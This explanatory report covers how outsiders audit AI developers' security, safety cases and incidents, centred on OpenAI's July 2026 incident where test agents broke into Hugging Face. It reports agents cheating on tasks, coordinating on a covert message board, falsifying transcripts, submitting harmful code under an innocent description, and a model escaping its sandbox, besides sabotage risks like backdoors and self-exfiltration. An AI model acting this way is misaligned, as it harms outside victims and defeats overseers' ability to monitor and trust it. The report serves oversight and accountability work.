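A security audit starts with the storage systems that hold the model's parameters. The auditor lists every account that can read or replace them, including software accounts, backup administrators, the cloud provider's staff and anyone who can grant themselves access. These accounts may far outnumber the people who need the parameters for their work. In 2024 the research institute RAND identified 38 ways to steal a model's parameters and described five levels of security that an auditor can use as criteria, ranging from stopping amateurs to withstanding the most capable states.

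With the company's permission, the auditor can place a file of random data beside the real model and try to copy that file out. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes. Copying 2 terabytes takes about four and a half hours at one gigabit per second, but more than 18 days if the company caps outgoing traffic at ten megabits per second. The auditor notes whether an alarm went off, how soon anyone responded and whether the access log identifies the person who made the copy.

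Someone who can't copy the parameters may still be able to change the model through its training data or code. The auditor can pick several changes to the training code and check whether a second person reviewed each one before it took effect.

Training computers should also be separate from the office network, the public product and the internet. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company isolated untrusted code more strongly, tightened network restrictions and reduced the permissions that staff or programs hold permanently. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that in August OpenAI was still improving how it collected and monitored security logs. An auditor examining earlier months would first have to find out which logs exist.

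Even after these changes, on 20 September, a model in training exploited a faulty setting in the system that looks up internet addresses and got limited access to the internet. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described training clusters cut off from the internet, with teams of the company's strongest models constantly trying to break out. An auditor should watch some of these attempts and choose others for the models to make. OpenAI also says it can stop further output from research workloads within 35 seconds, and an auditor could check this by timing it on a harmless run.

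To check how the company guards against insider threats, the auditor looks at background checks, contractors' access, and whether accounts are closed when people leave. The last check takes an afternoon and involves comparing the personnel department's list of leavers with the active accounts. The staff who watch for leaks could use their tools to find out who wrote to the auditor, so the company should forbid such searches and log every search its security staff make.

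AI agents with access to company systems are insiders too. Anthropic argued in February 2026 that its model Claude Opus 4.6 would not get higher security permissions than a single employee unless further safeguards were added. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) mostly accepted this, but pointed out that the model could probably look for weaknesses across far more of the company's systems than any one employee.

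### A safety case for one release

A safety case applies all this evidence to one decision. It has a main claim, an argument that breaks the claim into smaller ones, evidence for each, and assumptions that must hold for the evidence to count. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) limits the claim to deployment in a given context, so a case for letting pharmacists use an assistant doesn't justify letting parents use it. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) uses "safe enough" to mean that the system does not pose an unacceptable risk, so someone must still decide how much risk is acceptable.

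Suppose the provider has repaired the pharmacy assistant and wants to release version 3.3 to the public. Its main claim is that the assistant is safe enough to answer parents' questions about non-prescription medicines. The provider argues that few children will be harmed if wrong doses are rare, the filter stops most of them and staff quickly correct any error that recurs.

| Smaller claim | Evidence | Stated assumption |
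|---|---|---|
| Fewer than one in 1,000 answers recommends more than the official maximum dose | No such answer in 3,000 tests | The test questions resemble those that parents ask |
| The filter stops most of the remaining wrong doses | It stopped 380 of 400 planted wrong doses | The planted errors resemble real ones |
| Staff correct a recurring error within a day | In a drill, they corrected one in five hours | Someone is on duty at weekends |

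The auditor first looks for hazards missing from the provider's list. For example, a parent may already have given the child a cold remedy that contains the same painkiller. If the assistant then recommends a dose below the official maximum, the child can still get too much. The test results are correct, but they don't cover this danger. The auditor is more likely to think of it if they talk to pharmacists and read complaints before seeing the list.

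The drill is a weak part of the safety case because it began with an error that the filter had flagged, and staff only review conversations that the filter flags. The drill shows that staff act quickly once they know of a problem, but an error that the filter misses might recur for weeks without anyone noticing.

Evidence can go out of date even if the product stays the same. If the medicines regulator lowers the maximum dose of one painkiller after the test, the 3,000 answers will have been scored against an outdated limit.

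The case also leaves unstated an assumption about the strength of the medicine. The assistant gives doses in millilitres, which is safe only if the parent's bottle is the strength used to calculate the dose. One common children's painkiller comes in two strengths, 120 and 250 milligrams per 5 millilitres, so a 10-millilitre dose could contain either 240 or 500 milligrams.

The provider could make the assistant ask about other medicines and the strength on the label, send a random sample of unflagged conversations to a pharmacist, and score the saved answers against the new limit. It would then have to repeat the main test, because the new questions change how the assistant behaves. Until it has done so, the auditor should report that the safety case does not support a public release, which is a weaker finding than saying the assistant is dangerous.

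### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic has let outsiders challenge its real arguments in this way. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) set out the company's first such argument. Anthropic published it with an internal review and an outside one, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). In its February 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic argued that the risk of the model acting on its own in ways that contribute to a catastrophe was "very low but not negligible". The report examined eight ways this could happen, including the model hiding backdoors in code, poisoning the training data of later models, and copying itself out of the company.

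METR read the full text, including five passages that Anthropic removed from the public version. It also read a draft of the company's internal review, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions. METR agreed with the overall conclusion but had two main objections.

The first concerned Anthropic's tests for dangerous goals. Many used artificial scenarios that the model could probably recognise as tests, and Anthropic had not studied in depth how this affected the results. METR was therefore uncertain about the claim that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide such goals. METR had also seen the model cheat in 19 runs of its own tests, compared with five for the previous model, although it had not checked both models in the same way.

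METR also found little evidence that the model's abilities were limited. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey in which none of 16 employees believed that the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given better supporting tools. Five had first answered that this was likely or already possible, but changed their answers after the company followed up. METR could not tell how much pressure they had felt. To find out, an auditor would have to interview the five separately.

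Anthropic revised its report after seeing a draft of the review, and METR dropped two significant and six minor objections. For example, METR had objected that the first version traced dangerous goals mainly to reinforcement learning, when earlier training could also produce them. The overall verdict matched that of the METR (2026) review of the first version.

Anthropic told METR privately that its scan for harmful incentives had failed on 4 per cent of training environments, and that staff had checked these by hand. It also admitted that one test of covert sabotage was faulty and had probably overstated the model's skill. METR became slightly less worried about that skill but slightly more worried that other experiments had unnoticed faults.

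METR would have been less confident if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident. That evidence doesn't exist before a release, so the same safety case would have been weaker when Anthropic was deciding whether to release the model. Anthropic also had the right to veto publication of the review. It did not use the veto, and METR reworded only one minor point, but METR wants future agreements to let developers redact text without being able to block publication.

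In May, METR (2026) was more critical of another Anthropic report, on the risk that its models would automate research. It found the evidence inadequate, partly because Anthropic had counted one missing survey answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because later tests supported that conclusion and nobody had publicly reported such automation. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D"* notes that the report relied heavily on evidence that Anthropic had not published.

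METR's most recent review is its November report on the speed of Anthropic's development. METR worked with internal data and interviewed staff from 12 August to 29 October. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's estimate that the models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Employees had reported in informal polls that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR treated this as very weak evidence because people had put little effort into their answers and one person's gain does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

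Anthropic said in its public risk report in August that AI made its research significantly faster but probably not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). METR compared that report with a private version and other internal data, and concluded that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration at the time, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most useful.

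The finding bears on whether Anthropic is following its own policy, which sets a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". In a comment quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's Ajeya Cotra says she thinks the company has already crossed it. This is her own view, not a finding of the review. According to ETV Bharat, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish promised a report on where the company stands against the policy. An auditor should ask for the measurements behind that report and the date managers first saw them.

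### Safety cases before training

Anthropic's reports mainly concern models that already exist. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) proposes requiring developers to write structured safety documents before they continue any frontier reinforcement-learning run. Ideally, these documents would be safety cases. OpenAI called that goal an "aspirational north star" and doubted that arguments about AI could easily become as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

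Under the guidelines, developers should check training data for tasks that reward cheating, attack their own sandboxes (closed test environments), and keep transcripts in storage that nobody can edit. They should also measure how often a model recognises a test, and set a level at which they stop. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of the finished model inside or outside the company.

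Several senior managers would review each safety case, and any one of them could veto the run. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* lists research leaders, the head of safety and the chief scientist as reviewers. An unanswered high-priority alert would pause the run automatically. The managers responsible for a run would answer for its safety case in their performance reviews, which could make them take safety seriously or tempt them to classify fewer alerts as serious. An auditor should therefore check how staff classified a sample of alerts, and whether anyone has ever used the veto. Everyone on the list works for OpenAI, so an outside reviewer would add an independent check.

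In November, OpenAI reported that it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, doubts that the September guidelines would be enough but thinks fully implementing them would put OpenAI far ahead of current practice. On 30 November, OpenAI proposed that all developers show they have sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). The first threshold would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) notes that OpenAI left enforcement unresolved, and that outsiders cannot verify the figures it published on its progress because they come from internal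 code.

### The Nimrod and the limits of confidence

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably leaked onto a hot pipe. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had largely written the aircraft's safety case by 2004. In 2009, an independent review led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found that the safety case had missed the danger and was full of errors. The people involved had assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork.

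Critics see this as a weakness of the method. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has argued that people who set out to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is and overlook evidence that it isn't. A developer that has spent heavily on a model and announced a launch date has an even stronger motive to do this. Haddon-Cave nevertheless wanted to keep safety cases. He proposed calling them "risk cases", making them much shorter and having the people who know the aircraft write them.

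Supporters answer that a written argument forces a developer to state its reasons, so that others can challenge them. METR's reviews support this, because METR could dispute a particular sentence about 16 employees, which it could not have done if Anthropic had merely announced that the model was safe. But the reviews worked because METR had unpublished evidence and did not depend on the launch. The Nimrod's safety case also had an independent adviser, the defence company QinetiQ, but Haddon-Cave found that QinetiQ had failed to do its job properly.

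It is also hard to say how much confidence a safety case deserves. If a case needs ten smaller claims to be true, and each is independently 95 per cent likely, the chance that all ten are true is only about 60 per cent. But the claims are rarely independent, and the 95 per cent is usually a guess. In 2017, Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway at NASA examined twelve proposed methods of calculating such confidence and found that they could give implausible results. In 2025, Stephen Barrett and colleagues tried to quantify confidence in a safety case about AI and cyberattacks. They found it difficult, although the attempt helped them improve the argument.

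These calculations leave out any hazard that nobody has thought of, like the cold remedy in the pharmacy case. A developer can reduce that risk by paying a second team to write the strongest case against release, and giving the managers both documents before they decide. An auditor can then check whether the second team had the same access as the first, and what the managers did about its objections.

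## Investigating an incident

An investigator's first job after an incident is to stop the harm without destroying the evidence. The investigator then saves the versions and logs involved, works out the order of events and tests competing explanations, if possible by running the system again. Finally, the investigator looks for failings in the organisation, recommends changes and checks that someone makes them.

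One of the best-documented AI incidents happened at OpenAI in July 2026. The company was testing models on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. The models ran as agents in closed environments. Many of the agents found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. On 26 August, OpenAI published its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, and Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published an outside account, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, both non-profits that study AI safety.

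### Stopping the harm and keeping the evidence

Wiping a computer is often the quickest way to remove an intruder, but it also destroys the evidence. Responders should first disconnect the machine and copy its disks and memory. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants in a May workshop held by NIST, the US standards agency, warned that an AI agent can keep acting through other connected services after one machine is cut off. Responders therefore also have to cancel the agent's passwords and access keys, and should record which ones it held.

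OpenAI's response shows why responders should copy files before deleting them. The agents had stored files in an account on an outside service, and OpenAI saved copies when it removed them. On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials in the files and contacted the company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after its own break-in, and had come across the same outside account while investigating. This was strong evidence that the two companies were investigating the same event. If OpenAI had deleted the files without copying them, it might have taken much longer to discover this.

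OpenAI also copied the agents' message board on 20 July. By then, agents had gained enough control of the server that they could feasibly have changed old messages. Wijk and colleagues found no case in which an agent had succeeded and think it unlikely, but they could not rule it out. A continuously updated copy on storage the agents could not reach would have removed this doubt.

The investigator also needs the exact model, its instructions and tools, and the environment it ran in. On 16 October, NIST and two other US agencies published voluntary practices for incidents during AI training and testing. These include preserving the model's parameters and environments as far as an investigation requires, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. OpenAI kept the main model involved, an internal research model, but encrypted it and barred even its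 own researchers from using it. This was a reasonable precaution with a model that had just broken out of a test, but it prevented the outside team from questioning the model. OpenAI could have run a copy for the team on computers with no network connection, though preparing these would have taken time.

### Building a timeline

The best sources for a timeline are records that the suspected system could not write to, such as the logs of the computers that an agent contacted. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days in its forensic analysis, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Investigators could compare these actions with OpenAI's records.

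Outside logs help only if they are kept until someone investigates. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive of a security company notes that OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after its agents breached a system there, and that a false tip from an Anthropic model to Philadelphia police went undetected for 72 days. In either case, an organisation that deletes its logs after two months would have had none left to compare.

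OpenAI's transcripts gave rough start and end times for each run but no times for individual actions. Wijk and colleagues estimated the missing times from moments when an agent happened to see the current time, for example in a reply from a website. To test the method, they hid about 139,000 known times and estimated each from its neighbours. Half the estimates were within about 12 seconds of the true time, but the worst was about nine hours off. The order of two events a minute apart is therefore uncertain in places.

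OpenAI's report gives this sequence of warnings and responses:

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The report describes no response |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged suspicious network activity, which responders traced to an ExploitGym test and the message board | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
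| 4–5 July | The agents' activity made a shared server unavailable, and responders found that someone had taken administrator control of it | OpenAI took the server offline, saved its storage and set up a new one |
| 7 July | – | OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face's systems | OpenAI did not notice |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced a break-in | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data were affected |
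| 19 July | A monitoring tool flagged unusual account activity on the shared server | Responders investigated and stopped the ExploitGym tests |
| 20–21 July | Responders linked their own incident to the break-in | OpenAI informed Hugging Face, then the public |

### Testing rival explanations

The agents' messages and reasoning text suggest that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's scorer worked, not to steal the answers, as early accounts had said. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents worked out how to produce any answer within hours of finding each other, two days before the attack began. They kept working after that because they expected an automated scorer to read their transcripts and reject answers obtained by cheating. OpenAI had not set up any such check, so the agents could have submitted the answers and received full marks.

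This affects the fix, because protecting the answers better would not have removed the motive. In its own report, published the same day, OpenAI still describes the agents as inferring that Hugging Face might hold solutions to their tasks. The outside team had not seen that report before publication, so neither account was written in response to the other.

It is less clear why the agents cheated. ExploitGym's creators say that roughly 30 to 40 per cent of its tasks cannot be solved in the intended way. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) cites a figure from OpenAI's report which suggests that difficulty was a cause, as 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the board were among the hardest 22 per cent. Training may also have contributed. OpenAI trained the main model during weeks when an earlier message board was in use, and a researcher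 told the outside team that agents had learned to collaborate in certain cases. Some agents also had enough computing budget to keep trying for days.

An investigator could separate some of these causes by changing one condition at a time. Suppose OpenAI still has a checkpoint from before the first message board appeared. The investigator could put that checkpoint and the final model in a sealed environment with a harmless imitation of the board, then run each model 200 times on solvable tasks and 200 times on impossible ones. If both models use the board only when the task is impossible, impossible tasks are probably the main cause. If the final model uses it far more often on both kinds of task, something in the later training is more likely the cause.

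A single replay proves even less about a group of agents than about one agent. The 1,200 or so agents on the board influenced each other, so they are closer to one trial than to 1,200 independent ones. An investigator would have to run all of them together many times to find out how often such a group forms.

Investigators should also be slow to classify an incident. The October practices define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that the definition excludes actions caused by prompt injection, since the agent was then following an attacker's instructions. But investigators often don't learn whether anyone planted an instruction until the end of the investigation. At OpenAI, agents joined the attack after receiving requests and assignments from other agents,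 so their actions were neither clearly uninstructed nor clearly the result of prompt injection.

### From the faulty server to the company

The immediate causes of the break-in include unknown flaws in the shared server and a test full of impossible tasks. Investigators who looked only at these causes would recommend fixing the server and removing the tasks, but they would not explain why OpenAI missed the earlier warnings.

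According to OpenAI's account, responders knew on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, that agents were using the server as a message board. Yet OpenAI says that on 5 and 6 July the existence of the board and the significance of the messages were not apparent to the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents. The information did not reach the people who needed it before the tests resumed.

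An investigator would want to know what rule the on-call staff applied on 27 June, whom they told, whether they had the authority to stop the test, and who approved the restart on 7 July. The investigator would also need to count the similar alerts the staff had received that month, because an alert that looks damning afterwards may have been one of hundreds, most of them harmless. OpenAI accepts that it could have responded earlier to some of the signals and says it is still reviewing its process. The outside team's terms excluded OpenAI's safeguards and OpenAI's own investigation, so neither report explains why the test continued.

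OpenAI has since expanded the automated monitoring of its models' reasoning text. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of worrying activity, and expects them to pause the work if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm was false. It is also defining who may stop a test. The company says its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This is encouraging, but it is weak evidence that the monitor would catch the next incident, because OpenAI now knows what this one looked like. Outsiders could provide a better check by staging several unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour and timing the response.

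Recommendations also need follow-up. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief of September 2026, recommends that the law require developers to plan their repairs, with someone checking that they carry them out and other developers learning the lessons. On 20 September, another OpenAI model in training obtained limited internet access, which showed that the company's network controls still had gaps two months after the break-in.

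### Six days at OpenAI

On 29 July, METR and OpenAI agreed that the outside team would answer seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they concealed their actions, whether they collaborated, and whether the design of the test contributed. OpenAI had asked for the last question.

The team planned a single two-day visit. The team began with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected and a partial reconstruction of the message board. During the visit, it asked for more and received about 200 further transcripts. It did not receive the full copy of the board, which held more than 70,000 messages and files, until late on the last day. The team therefore had to state in its first draft that it could not reach confident conclusions.

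OpenAI invited the team back on 5 and 6 August. To find out how much was missing, the team took 100 messages at random, found 15 that concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and searched its transcripts for the agents that had written them. It found only three of those agents. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and concluded that the team had about 30 per cent of the relevant activity. The team had proposed a broader set of data on 3 August, but OpenAI had preferred to go ahead without it because collecting the data would take time.

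For the third visit, on 15 and 16 August, OpenAI supplied nearly 1,200 transcripts chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the board. Some overlapped with transcripts the team already had, so its total was now about 1,300. This time the team traced 99 of 100 random messages to an agent in the set. By the usual statistical bound, up to about 5 per cent of messages could still have come from other agents, and parts of many transcripts were missing. The team learned only on this visit that agents had falsified parts of about 7 per cent of the reviewed transcripts, apparently as small tests.

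The sampling check was one of the best parts of the inquiry because it turned a suspicion about missing data into a number that OpenAI could repeat and act on. It also showed how much the inquiry depended on OpenAI's cooperation. If OpenAI had not issued two more invitations, the public would have received a report based on a minority of the evidence.

The team spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. It could request data but not search OpenAI's systems itself. METR took no payment, but OpenAI gave the team roughly $400,000 worth of free use of its models for the analysis.

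OpenAI could redact any non-public information. The team was free to describe its terms, and according to a statement at the top of the report, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions except where noted. The team's private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version. The rest are paraphrased or omitted, so readers have to trust the team's reading of them. OpenAI's own report contains no code and does not give the agents' prompt, as Forlini points out, whereas Hugging Face published specific lines of code in its account.

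### AI tools as investigators

A team of three could not have read all 1,300 transcripts in six days. Many ran to millions of tokens. If each were two million tokens, or about 1.5 million words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need 100 hours per transcript and 130,000 hours for all of them, which is about 65 years of full-time work. Wijk and colleagues therefore had AI agents search the transcripts, sort the messages and write summaries. They then checked selected passages themselves.

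These tools made serious mistakes. One missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and the team did not notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Together they produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which was often hard to follow and buried the important findings. The team ran twelve searches of the full set for particular kinds of behaviour, but did not have time to read much of the output from several of them, including one on how agents evaded security checks.

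The tools' analyses also tended to favor the agents they were studying. In one case, an agent had submitted harmful code to Hugging Face under an innocent description, and the analysis tool did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the team asked a second tool to review the case, it suggested that the first had been too harsh, partly because the other agents had approved the submission.

The analysis tools ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the OpenAI model that also powered about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack. Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that the model lied to them, but they are not confident that they would have noticed. This arrangement resembles asking a suspect's colleague to summarise the files, which a human investigation would probably not accept.

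A different model would reduce this risk. OpenAI would probably not send its transcripts to another developer, but the team could run an openly available model on OpenAI's computers and compare the two sets of findings. As with any automatic scorer, people should also check the tool on passages they have already classified and on a random sample of those it did not flag.

### Was the inquiry independent?

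The strongest criticism comes from Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI, who wrote that, as far as they knew, everyone who had examined the incident did so at OpenAI's discretion and with its consent. Their article, quoted in Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'*, argues that no US agency has both the mandate and the expertise to investigate the technical facts and OpenAI's conduct. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) cites the short visits and the unreliable AI analysis, and concludes that the assessment is not a complete study. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but Wijk and colleagues acknowledge both weaknesses themselves.

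In a footnote, they acknowledge that METR's work relies on good relationships with companies, and that they worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. These concerns affected their choices while drafting and negotiating redactions, but they stand by their substantive conclusions. In defence of the investigation, they say that OpenAI answered questions openly, shared more data when asked and brought them in while its own investigation was still under way. They also argue that they could not have done a similar investigation in the time available without AI tools.

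If the team had refused such narrow terms, the public would have had only OpenAI's account, without the evidence about the scorer or the estimate of how much data was missing. The team also described the limits of its work fully enough that critics could cite that description against it. The inquiry deserves credit as a study of what the agents did in one week of July, but it cannot support a conclusion about whether OpenAI acted responsibly, because OpenAI did not let the team examine that question.

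Later agreements have improved some of these terms but still restrict what investigators can do with interviews. According to Mowshowitz, Apollo Research may publish something it learned from OpenAI employees only if the company formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may disclose that refusal. These conditions guard against publishing rumours, but they give OpenAI some influence over whether its employees' testimony about its conduct is published.

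METR had set out a more ambitious plan on 28 July, the day before it agreed terms with OpenAI. Under the proposal, as The Decoder describes it, developers would keep a systematic record of incidents in which agents acted against their users' or developers' intentions, and investigate the most serious ones in depth. Independent researchers would lead these investigations or at least review them thoroughly. The researchers would try to trace the behaviour to particular training runs and judge whether the planned fixes would remove the cause. METR had already documented 44 incidents at four developers, so such investigations would be regular work.

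| What METR's proposal called for | What the team had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the main model |
| Complete transcripts, or environments to reconstruct the events | About 1,300 transcripts from the week of the attack and one from June |
| Interviews with staff | Nine researchers |
| Searches of training data for similar behaviour | Outside the agreed scope |
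| Experiments that remove part of the training data | Outside the agreed scope |
| A judgement on the planned repairs | Outside the agreed scope |
| Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days on site |

METR accepts that quicker, narrower inquiries are useful too, because they give the public basic facts early. Most of the missing items in the table would explain the cause. Removing training data and retraining a large model may be too expensive, but searching the data for earlier examples of the same behaviour would cost much less and should be part of any serious investigation.

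### The transport-safety model

Arnold and Llerena want Congress to create a body for AI like the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates air crashes and major accidents in other forms of transport. Congress separated the NTSB from the Department of Transportation in the 1970s so that it could criticise the department's regulators. The president appoints its five members with the Senate's consent, and no more than three may belong to the same party. The board's independence has limits, since President Trump removed one of the members in May 2025.

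The NTSB can investigate without being invited. It can demand documents and testimony, enter accident scenes and take custody of wreckage. Aircraft operators must preserve the wreckage and their records until the NTSB takes custody of them. An equivalent body for AI could have demanded the main model's transcripts on 21 July instead of waiting until mid-August, and could have questioned the staff who were on call on 27 June.

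The board still relies on the companies it investigates. Under its party system, it invites organisations such as the airline and the engine maker to supply experts, who work in groups under the board's investigators. Lawyers, insurers and people representing claimants may not take part, and accident victims and their families have no comparable role. The parties help establish the facts and can propose conclusions, but the board decides on the probable cause and writes the report. In 2000, the research institute RAND warned that the system creates conflicts of interest, because the parties are also likely defendants.

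Like METR's team, the NTSB has had to rely on a company it was investigating. After a fatal crash in Florida in 2016 involving Tesla's Autopilot, it needed Tesla to decode the car's data because the format was proprietary. In 2018, while investigating another fatal Autopilot crash in California, the NTSB removed Tesla as a party to the investigation for publishing information about the accident before investigators had checked it, though Tesla said it had withdrawn. The investigation continued without Tesla as a party, whereas METR's would have ended if OpenAI had stopped cooperating.

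Compulsory powers do not guarantee that a company will follow an investigator's recommendations, and the NTSB cannot enforce its own. In February 2020 its chairman complained that Tesla had not formally answered recommendations sent 881 days earlier, although the other five carmakers that received them had replied. A body investigating AI incidents would need at least a legal deadline for answers, such as the 90 days the Department of Transportation has to respond to the NTSB.

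Senator Edward Markey has introduced a bill to create a five-member Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations. ExecutiveGov's *Cybersecurity Bill Seeks Independent Cyber Incident Probe* reports that the board could issue subpoenas, would have to publish its findings and would not be a regulator. It would also run a voluntary, anonymised system for reporting near misses. According to SC Media's *New bill proposes federal board to investigate AI-driven cyberattacks*, the board would review attacks by AI agents that affect federal systems or critical infrastructure. A break-in at a company like Hugging Face might therefore fall outside its remit. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that the White House told developers in October to disclose incidents immediately. That instruction does not appoint anyone to investigate them.

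### Candour and the victims' need for evidence

US law bars the use of NTSB reports in civil suits for damages over the accidents they describe. The argument for this rule is that people speak more freely when their words are less likely to hurt them or their employer in a lawsuit. For example, the person at OpenAI who advised on 27 June that the test could continue might honestly explain that the team saw such alerts every day and had no rule for agents that exchanged messages. Other developers could learn a great deal from that. But if a claimant could read the investigators' conclusions to a jury, the company's lawyers would probably tell this person to say as little as possible, and would dispute every sentence of the report.

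This argument is hard to test because nobody can see what witnesses hold back. Aviation offers some indirect support. Since 1976, NASA has run a confidential scheme in which pilots and others report their own mistakes in return for limited protection from penalties, and it receives tens of thousands of reports a year. But most concern events that hurt nobody, so they do not show how candid people are after an accident that leads to claims for damages.

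Victims have a strong argument for allowing official reports in court. Their own experts can often examine the wreckage after a plane crash, but after an AI incident the developer may hold the model, the transcripts and the prompt, and reading them may take hundreds of thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The official report could be the only explanation of the cause that a victim can afford, and excluding it would help careless developers most.

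The NTSB's rule is a better model than a general promise of secrecy because it is narrower. Claimants can usually use the investigators' factual reports, but not the board's conclusions about the cause. The board's staff may testify about what they observed but not give their opinions on it. A company can't keep its maintenance records from a court by giving them to the board. A judge can privately examine unpublished parts of cockpit voice recordings and, if a fair trial requires it, release them to the two sides under restrictions.

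The same division could work for AI. A law could protect what employees tell investigators and the investigators' opinions about the cause, while leaving logs, model versions, test results and emails from the time available to claimants. It should also let a victim's experts use the investigators' tools and their index of the transcripts, since most people could do little with raw access to 1,300 transcripts. GovAI recommends trying out legal protection for developers that report incidents early and candidly. A developer should lose that protection if it withholds relevant records, and should not get it for an inquiry whose questions and redactions it controls.

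## What regulators can require developers to hand over

METR's team spent six days at OpenAI because that was how long OpenAI agreed to. A regulator with legal powers doesn't need the developer's consent, but these powers differ a great deal between countries, and those written specifically for frontier developers only became enforceable in 2026.

### Ten powers, and what fails without them

An investigation can't begin until the regulator knows that something has happened. If developers have no duty to report incidents, the regulator has to rely on reports from victims, who may not realise that an AI agent was involved. The evidence also has to survive until the investigator asks for it. Without the power to issue a preservation order, the investigator must trust the company to stop routinely deleting data.

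A regulator that can't demand documents sees only those the company chooses to share. It can use training data and source code to check narrower questions, such as whether a dataset contained dangerous advice or whether engineers had connected a filter. It can check the developer's account of how the model behaves by testing the model. Interviews under oath cover what nobody wrote down, such as why, two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI's on-call staff let a test continue. A power to enter premises is useful when the investigator suspects the company's list of machines or files is incomplete.

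Few regulators could make sense of a frontier model on their own, so they need the power to appoint outside experts. They also need the power to suspend a dangerous system during the investigation, or the harm may continue until the final report. If a company risks nothing by giving false answers, the regulator can't rely on any of its answers.

This is the position in December 2026:

| Power | EU | US federal | US states | UK | Australia |
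|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | Most capable models now; high-risk systems from December 2027 | No general AI duty | California now; New York from January 2027 | Personal-data breaches; no AI duty | Personal-data breaches; AI duty proposed |
| Preservation orders | AI Office, for companies it supervises | No AI-specific order; destroying evidence can be a crime | As at federal level | Ofcom, after a child's death | No AI-specific order |
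| Documents | Yes | FTC | Attorneys general | Information Commissioner | ACCC |
| Data and source code | Yes, with conditions on code for high-risk systems | FTC | Attorneys general | Information Commissioner, for personal data | ACCC |
| Access to test a model | Yes | By agreement | By agreement | By agreement | Proposed |
| Interviews | Not for general-purpose models | FTC, under oath | Attorneys general, under oath | Information Commissioner | ACCC, under oath |
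| Entry to premises | For AI systems, not general-purpose models | With a criminal search warrant | With a criminal search warrant | Information Commissioner | ACCC, with a warrant |
| Outside experts | Commission appoints them | FTC can hire them | Attorneys general can hire them | Information Commissioner can require an expert report | Proposed |
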